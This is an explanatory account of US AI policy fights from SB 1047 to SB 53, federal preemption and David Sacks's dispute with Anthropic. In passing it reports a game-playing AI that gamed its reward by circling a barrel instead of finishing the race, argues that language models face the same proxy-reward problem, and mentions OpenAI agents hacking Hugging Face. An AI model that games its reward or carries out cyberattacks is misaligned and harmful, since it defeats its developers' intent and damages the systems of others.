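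Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* compared holding AI developers liable for misuse of their models to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist". Its example was a hacker who writes his own malicious code and asks an AI model only for a convincing email. The bill would not have treated that as critical harm, because even the July text counted a cyberattack only if the model gave precise instructions for it, and excluded harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

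Anthropic (2024) had considered a similar comparison and agreed that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, because the manufacturer can't prevent it. But it argued that developers can train an AI system to refuse, and so have a duty to try. This argument works for a model on the company's own computers but is much less convincing for an open model, because anyone can undo the training.

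The bill would not have ended open-source AI, because it did not cover smaller models, but it might well have stopped companies from publishing the most powerful ones. Many of its supporters would have thought that right for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, while its opponents would have considered it a serious loss even for such a model.

### Did it rest on science fiction?

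Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this". He would have preferred a narrower bill about specific near-term harms. Andrew Ng told KQED that the bill should have regulated actual applications instead of "hypothetical risks".

In 2024 the risks were indeed hypothetical. Anthropic, which took them very seriously, acknowledged that most AI systems could not yet cause such harm, though it thought they probably would be able to soon. The Assembly committee's analysis mentioned "human extinction". The bill's findings named biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, all of which already existed, and did not mention extinction. It was still uncertain whether AI would make these weapons and attacks much easier to build or use.

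The "science fiction" label was therefore a forecast, and part of it has proved wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The damage fell far short of the bill's $500 million threshold, but the attack showed that AI systems can carry out real cyberattacks.

a16z argued more carefully that the bill was unnecessary, because making bioweapons and attacking computer networks are already crimes. Those laws punish the attacker. They do little to make the developer check beforehand whether its model would help.

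### Wiener's error and Anthropic's change of position

Wiener was usually more accurate than his opponents, but he misdescribed his own bill at least once. On 1 July he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's 3 July text allowed fines for any violation from 2026, even if no one had been harmed.

In a letter on 23 July, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. The company thought that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Its leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The state might impose the wrong measures on everyone, so Anthropic wanted to let companies write their own plans and hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. But a company that causes thousands of deaths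 may be unable to pay the damages.

Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic asked for, including removing the Frontier Model Division and fines in cases where no harm had occurred. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud companies check who their largest customers were. On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

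### Supporters and polls

Two of the field's founders supported the bill in a letter with colleagues. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Elon Musk, whose AI company, xAI, would probably have had to comply, wrote on X in late August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it.

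Wiener's allies also cited polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians after telling them that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. Martin Casado, who leads AI investing at a16z, denied that the bill was popular and pointed to "massive public outcry" among researchers and businesses, according to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill*.

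The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got a very different result in its poll, with only 28% supporting the bill and 46% opposing it. The Chamber told respondents that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them.

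| Who paid for the poll | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Safety tests, and liability for careless developers | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new agency, fines for start-ups, lost jobs | 28% | 46% |

Few respondents had probably read the bill, so they were mostly judging the poll's description of it. The institute's wording mentioned no costs. The Chamber's was worse, because it left out the bill's purpose and implied that small companies would pay fines that only the developer of a $100 million model could incur. The polls show that Californians liked safety tests and disliked bureaucrats, but a governor could learn little from them about SB 1047.

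### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He did not repeat the claims about prison or science fiction. His main objection was that the bill sorted models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model for risky or trivial work. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

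Size is a crude measure of danger. The Assembly committee had conceded in June that a model below the threshold might one day cause critical harm, and that models above it might prove harmless. The European Union had set a threshold ten times lower. Wiener defended the threshold in the bill as a simple way to spare developers whose models were known to be safe. The bill also let the state update the computing threshold from 2027.

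Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too is an odd reason for a veto. If they are, the law should cover more of them, which would have burdened the start-ups that opponents said they were protecting. Judging a model by its use, as he preferred, works well when a hospital or a bank uses it, but less well when a terrorist asks a general-purpose chatbot about viruses.

It is hard to establish how much the lobbying influenced Newsom. Twelve days before the veto, he told an audience at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that he worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open source. So at least one of the opponents' arguments had reached him, though he could have found it persuasive without any pressure. Lovely's *Lies and deception* traces some disputed claims through the campaign. Li and several members of Congress made the claims, Nancy Pelosi cited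 Li and those members when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members as a reason for a veto. a16z had invested in a company Li had founded. Lovely is a critic of a16z, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which recounts the political fight, relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

The campaign's effect on the bill's text is clearer. Brookings found that Wiener had changed the bill partly to answer objections that misdescribed it. Caltech researchers, for instance, had complained that developers could never prove a model safe, although the bill at that time expressly did not require certainty. Wiener lowered the standard anyway, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom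 Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on rules for the most advanced models, and Wiener used the group's work to write a second bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the bill back to SB 1047 and records that an earlier version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's RAISE Act later took a similar approach.

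SB 53 kept SB 1047's transparency requirements. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who report safety concerns. Senator Scott Wiener's office described this as putting the companies' existing promises into law. Developers must report most incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had asked for in 2024. The law does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and its rules on liability for catastrophic harm. A company that breaks its published plan can be fined up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million.

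The new law still sorts models by size, applying to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the bill Newsom vetoed. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

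## How leading investors moved toward Trump and their view became federal policy

The best-known politicians on both sides of the fight over SB 1047 were Democrats. During that fight, the founders of a16z endorsed Donald Trump for president. By the following spring, people who shared their view of AI regulation were running AI policy in the White House.

### The endorsement

Neither founder of Andreessen Horowitz was a lifelong Republican. Marc Andreessen supported Barack Obama in 2008, Mitt Romney in 2012 and Hillary Clinton in 2016, and Ben Horowitz had given mostly to Democrats. In December 2023 Horowitz announced that the firm would start donating to politicians who favoured technology. By the following July it had put nearly $50 million into political committees, according to *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024). Most of the money went to Fairshake,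 the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Fairshake supported candidates of both parties, but in the primaries it spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that big companies use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" and that the government had become far more hostile to start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They promised to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party". Their complaints covered crypto enforcement, blocked mergers, banking and taxes. In their only line on AI, they accused regulators of preparing to do to AI what they had done to crypto, and they did not mention catastrophic risk. Although they presented their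 case as one for small companies, their firm, a16z, managed tens of billions of dollars and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta.

Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) announced in the podcast *Trump Vs. Biden* that they would vote for Trump. They gave three reasons, which Hetzner (2024) reported in detail in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*.

Andreessen called taxes "the final straw". The Biden administration had proposed a 25% minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, counting gains on assets they had not sold. A founder whose shares were worth $200 million on paper could owe up to $50 million without having received any cash. Andreessen said this would make start-ups "completely implausible" and put firms like his out of business. The lack of cash is a real problem, but the Treasury had foreseen it, and its proposal let people whose wealth was mostly in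 hard-to-sell assets put off the tax until they sold, in return for a charge.

Their second reason was crypto, in which a16z had invested heavily. Andreessen complained of a "brutal assault" by regulators who brought cases one at a time instead of writing clear rules. Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) judged that the two men took this grievance most personally.

The third was Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Andreessen said would create "an OPEC of AI". The order required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of its safety tests. It did not set up a licensing system, and no company had yet trained a model with that much computation. The order placed no requirements on start-ups, though they could reasonably fear that stricter rules would follow.

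*Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz planned to donate significant sums to Trump's campaign. Each gave $2.5 million to a super PAC that supported him. In October 2024, after Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also donate to groups supporting her because she was a friend, but the firm's position did not change.

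### What did Biden's officials say?

In the July podcast, Andreessen said he had told White House officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, might end up banning kinds of mathematics. He said an official replied that the government had classified "whole entire areas of physics" in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics of AI. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces part of the podcast, in which the two men name Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary among the officials they had met.

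Andreessen gave a fuller account after the election. When Joe Rogan asked what a person does after such a meeting, he answered, "You endorse Donald Trump," as Power Line (2024) recorded. He also said officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", a remark that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, later repeated. He may well have had both reasons for backing Trump, but in July he had stressed the tax proposal, and in November, after Trump had won, he stressed the meetings about AI.

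Nobody has published a recording of these conversations. Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three companies, denied having heard of any such plan, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said after leaving office that the administration had been laying a foundation for powerful AI that it expected to arrive under its successors, but his statement doesn't establish what anybody told Andreessen.

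The administration's public decisions don't fit a plan to limit AI to a few companies. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the endorsement, the Commerce Department advised against restricting openly published models, which many start-ups depend on, and recommended that the government watch for dangers instead. Officials do speculate aloud, so one may have said what Andreessen remembers, but no such policy followed. Universities still teach first-year students linear algebra, which he feared would become a state secret.

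### From investors' posts to official texts

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks as his adviser on AI and crypto. Sacks had donated to Clinton in 2016, but in June 2024 he co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that brought in about $12 million. Trump then appointed Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z, as senior policy adviser on AI.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Andreessen had used the phrase "global AI dominance" in 2023, when he warned that China might win it.

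On 11 February Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. The first of these summits, in Britain in 2023, had been about safety. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and a plan that avoided "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

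Vance also gave a short version of Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. He said the people who most aggressively demand regulation are very often those with "an incumbent advantage", so when one of them asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. That is a good question about any rule, but his claim about who demands regulation was weaker, because Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047 six months earlier.

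| Idea | Earlier use by investors | Official use |
|---|---|---|
| "Global AI dominance" | Andreessen's essay, June 2023 | Trump's order, January 2025 |
| "Little tech" | Andreessen and Horowitz, July 2024 | Vance in Paris, February 2025 |
| Caution stops innovation | Andreessen's manifesto, October 2023, and Horowitz in the July 2024 podcast | Vance in Paris, February 2025 |
| Large firms want safety rules in order to shut out rivals | Andreessen's essay, June 2023 | Vance in Paris, February 2025, and Sacks's "regulatory capture" charge against Anthropic that October, which Semafor reported |

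Shared phrases show that people move in the same circles, but they don't establish who persuaded whom. In December 2023, seven months before a16z's founders endorsed him, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, and when Horowitz heard it read out on the podcast, he said it sounded "like a good plan to me". Vance had been a venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his fund. At a Senate hearing five days before the endorsement, Vance warned that big companies talked about safety to get rules that suited them. The investors had found a party that already largely agreed with them, and they added money, a vocabulary and people to fill government jobs.

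Vance ended by saying that concerns about safety don't all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Krishnan helped to shape, had roughly the same priorities. It mostly called for removing regulations and building data centres, but also for research into how models work and testing them for national security risks. In June the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute but kept its staff working on tests.

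The investors lost some of their influence over policy in 2026. By May, officials were discussing a government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea they had once mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan left at the end of June to start a policy institution. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, coordinated AI policy instead for eight months of the year, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Trump was also considering whether the government should buy stakes in AI companies, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Owning part of the leading companies would bring the government closer to the partnership Andreessen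 said he feared than anything in Biden's order.

### The attempt to block state laws

After SB 1047, the investors' main aim in Washington was preemption, meaning a federal measure that overrides state laws on the same subject. They argue that a start-up can't afford to follow fifty sets of AI rules, and that one large state can in practice write rules for the whole country. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, although most never became law. Opponents answer that Congress has passed no general AI law, so blocking the state laws would leave almost nothing in their place. Many on both sides would accept a single national law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether states should have to stop regulating AI before it exists.

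In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes, and Republicans had 53. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern money, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, tied the ban to federal funds for broadband.

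Many Republicans objected to the clause, including seventeen governors who wrote to congressional leaders against it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it, and said she would otherwise have voted no. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions, but withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

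The vote count overstates the opposition. Once Blackburn withdrew, the clause was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A vote on the ten-year ban alone would have been much closer. Still, the clause's supporters could not find 50 senators to back it in a chamber their party controlled.

Republicans tried again that November, looking for another bill to carry language that would block states from enforcing their AI laws, most likely the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told other agencies to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked Sacks and a colleague to draft a federal law that would leave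 state child-safety laws alone. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do it.

By 2026, proposals in Congress to override state AI laws offered supporters of regulation something in exchange. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft in which Senate negotiators went further. It would override state laws, but it would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block a model it considered unsafe. That blocking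 power goes beyond anything in SB 1047. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, and Trump still opposed regulation.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Two and a half years after the endorsement, the investors had got Biden's order revoked but were still without federal preemption of state laws.

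### Is opposition to AI safety a project of the right?

The claim that opposition to AI safety rules is a right-wing position has some support, because the most powerful opponents of AI rules since January 2025 have been a Republican president and his advisers. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the 99 to 1 vote, in which Republicans stopped the ban.

Trump's supporters also included conservatives who wanted nearly the opposite of what the investors wanted from him. Conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon distrust large technology companies and fear for workers, children and religion. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, a stricter approach than California's SB 53. Bannon signed the call for a ban on superintelligence.

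Some Democrats also side with the investors. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported a federal pause on state AI laws. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the party's largest donors, opposed the 2023 call for a pause in AI development and argues that society should release AI widely and fix problems as they appear. Ron Conway, a longtime Democratic donor, has helped fund Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. Hoffman and Conway were among more than 100 venture capitalists who pledged in the summer of 2024 to vote for Harris.

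Elon Musk is the hardest person to sort by party in this debate, because he has both warned about AI and backed Republicans. He signed the pause letter in 2023. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024 and spent more than $250 million to elect him and other Republicans. That December, Fortune (2024) described Musk as a supporter of SB 1047, which Trump's other technology backers had opposed. Musk's support for Trump did not stop him from revoking Biden's AI order.

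The large American donors to AI safety have mostly been Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's biggest funder, gave about $20 million to help elect Clinton in 2016 and about $50 million for Biden in 2020. Sam Bankman-Fried gave roughly $40 million in the 2022 elections. Nearly all of the publicly reported money went to Democrats, though he later claimed to have secretly given Republicans as much. Republicans therefore have some reason to wonder about the politics of groups that warn about AI with Moskovitz's funding, as Democrats do about the politics of a16z.

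But a donor's party is a poor guide to what the donor thinks about AI. Two other major funders, Jaan Tallinn of Estonia and the Canadian programmer Vitalik Buterin, are foreigners, whom US law generally bars from giving to candidates. The day after a16z's endorsement, Buterin published an essay warning people not to choose a politician merely for being "pro-crypto". Two of the earliest large donors to AI safety work later became among Trump's best-known backers. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Peter Thiel, who now associates AI risk advocates with the Antichrist, helped fund Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s.

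## David Sacks and the charge that Anthropic sells fear to win regulation

In Paris, JD Vance told officials to ask who would benefit when a large company requests safety rules. Eight months later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of frightening people in order to win regulation that hurt start-ups.

### Clark's essay and the replies to it

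Sacks was answering Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic and ran its policy work. Clark's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) compared people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but Clark wrote that with AI we find "true creatures" when we do the same.

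Clark's best evidence was an old experiment. In December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about a system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system earned points for hitting a barrel, so the boat kept circling back to the same one, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark argued that a language model trained to be helpful presents the same problem, because developers can reward only something that roughly matches what they want. He added that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. To him it didn't matter whether this was self-awareness or a kind of role-play, since nobody could fully explain or predict it either way.

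Clark's requests were milder than his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. But a suspicious reader could find support for Sacks in the essay's statements that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that some crisis would surely come. Clark also raised the question of motive, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

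He posted the essay on 13 October 2025. The next day Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. The second claim is hard to believe as stated, because many of the AI bills that states considered that year concerned matters such as deepfakes, which have little to do with Anthropic's warnings. However, Anthropic had supported SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed two weeks earlier.

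Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, an Anthropic investor, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Anthropic's chief executive gave the fullest reply a week later. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups buy Claude, so harming them would make no sense. This last argument answers only part of the charge, because Sacks could still worry about start-ups that want to compete with Anthropic.

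Amodei spent much of the statement addressing a different suspicion, that Anthropic was an enemy of the president. He cited a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, the company's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan and the former Trump officials on its advisory council. He said Anthropic had opposed only one proposed provision in Trump's budget bill, the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

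In November Sacks extended the accusation from Anthropic to a movement. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he attributed Americans' distrust of AI to a $1 billion campaign by the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He meant a network of organisations funded by rich effective altruists, including Dustin Moskovitz and, before his fraud conviction, Sam Bankman-Fried.

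Moskovitz's foundation alone has spent roughly $50 million a year on AI risk, some of it on technical research that the public never sees. It is unclear whether this money explains public opinion. People also dislike AI because they fear for their jobs or don't want a data centre next door, and they can reach those views without AI risk advocates. To support his theory, Sacks would need evidence that the campaigns changed people's minds.

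The theory is also hard to reconcile with the charge against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety joined a coalition against Anthropic in November 2026, and many advocates want far stricter rules than the company does. The movement would be unlikely to attack Anthropic if the two were working together to give the company an advantage.

Sacks was a government official when he made both accusations. He held the White House post from January 2025 until 26 March 2026, when he said in a television interview that his time as a special government employee was over, Reuters reported. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) explained that such employees may serve only 130 days, which in his case were not consecutive. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but doesn't run policy. Some news outlets continued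 to call him a top Trump adviser on AI, which was loosely true, although he had left the White House post.

Sacks's investments are as much a reason to examine his opposition to Anthropic's proposals as Anthropic's revenue is to examine the proposals themselves. Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI and crypto investments who steered policy to the industry's benefit. The New York Times made a similar case in a long profile in November 2025. His spokesperson replied that he "wants the entire American tech stack to win", according to emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025).

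### From fear as marketing to a "DMV for AI"

Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could make the United States lose its race with China. By April the charge was that fear helps sell AI. As Alexander describes the reasoning, an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do office work. Yann LeCun, like Sacks, is impatient with the warnings, but he thinks they are terrible marketing.

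In June Sacks presented "doomerism" as a cause of the left, and Gary Marcus objected. The description fits Moskovitz's politics but not those of Steve Bannon or Senator Josh Hawley, who also want strict rules for AI.

The argument became more specific in August, on the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, for setting the record straight, but added that serious people believed the story because it fit Amodei's public messages. This is a much weaker claim than Baker's first, because a rumour can fit someone's public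 messages and still be false.

Amodei rarely posts on X, but he answered Baker there at length on 15 August. He rejected the choice between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and wide distribution. He wrote that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does, and that a fair regulator could likewise limit the powerful. He thinks AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need enormous amounts of computing. In his view, openly published models help only somewhat, since people still need chips to run them.

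Baker had also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the industry faced a crisis of trust and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the US state office that issues driving licences and is known for long queues. He predicted that a testing backlog would delay models while China, without such rules, moved ahead. "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," he wrote, and "we believe it is too powerful to centralize."

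His worry about queues is reasonable, but it depends on how many models the law covers. Suppose an agency can test ten models a month and developers submit twelve. After a year, 24 models are waiting and a new one has to wait about two and a half months, which is a long time in AI. If the law covers only the few most capable models, developers might submit two a month and no queue would form.

Kahn defended the DMV, writing that most people want the state to license drivers and inspect cars. He argued that regulation isn't the main reason the car industry has few manufacturers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face plenty of rules. He also noted that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. But a restaurant can open without developing new technology, so his comparison is weak evidence about industries where the leaders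 are racing one another.

### The argument in four steps

Sacks's charge is easier to test as a series of claims:

1. Safety rules cost money to follow.
2. Large companies bear the cost more easily than small ones.
3. Anthropic knows this, and supports the rules because of it.
4. Its warnings are therefore insincere, or at least deserve less weight.

Safety rules cost money, but estimates of the amount are low. Alexander estimates that proposed rules would cost at most 1–2% of what it costs to train a model, according to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, an essay replying to him. On a $1 billion training run, that is at most $20 million.

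The burden on small companies depends on how the law is written. Suppose a law costs every company it covers $10 million a year in tests, reports and lawyers. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it would pay about 0.015% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay half, which would ruin it. This is the situation Sacks describes. But if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing. A company just above that line, which few people would call small, would still pay about 2% of its revenue, 130 times Anthropic's share.

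The laws Anthropic has supported mostly work this way. Amodei wrote in August that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones, such as stricter tests for the most capable models. He said SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain size. That slightly overstates the exemption in SB 53, because a company with lower revenue still has some duties if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Training at that scale cost around $100 million in 2024, so ordinary start-ups don't do it.

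| Proposal | Anthropic's position | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | States, which could not have enforced most of their AI laws |
| SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
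| Draft federal bill (2026) | Wrote it | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, according to Sacks |

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which also counts against the theory that safety rules help big AI developers in general. In August 2026 Amodei recalled that six months earlier most of the industry was still trying to get Washington to override every state's rules.

This does not rule out a narrower version of the theory. Economists have long observed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Anthropic already published a safety plan and tested its models, so SB 53 required little that it wasn't doing. A competitor that had spent less on safety would have had to catch up. Anthropic's support for limits on selling chips to China can be read the same way, since Chinese developers are competitors too. Amodei points out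 that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. Anthropic could lose that revenue and still gain from the rules, but neither would show whether the rules are good.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence for Sacks's charge came in October 2026, a year after he first made it, when Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to members of Congress. Sacks wrote on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for the leading companies but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations.

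The threshold is a tenth of California's. A training run that size cost about $10 million at 2024 prices, which many start-ups can raise, and the cost falls every year. Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A company could therefore use 1% of the leaders' computing power and still reach the threshold. How much this would hurt start-ups depends on whether the final bill also exempts companies by revenue, as SB 53 largely does. A low threshold could be justified on safety grounds, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, but such a threshold is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller companies.

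Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws and let AI companies pay the evaluators who inspect them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

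Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, wrote that some advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft put ideas it had published months earlier into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, countered that a draft shows what a company is asking for, and that Anthropic had apparently been content to ask for what was in this one.

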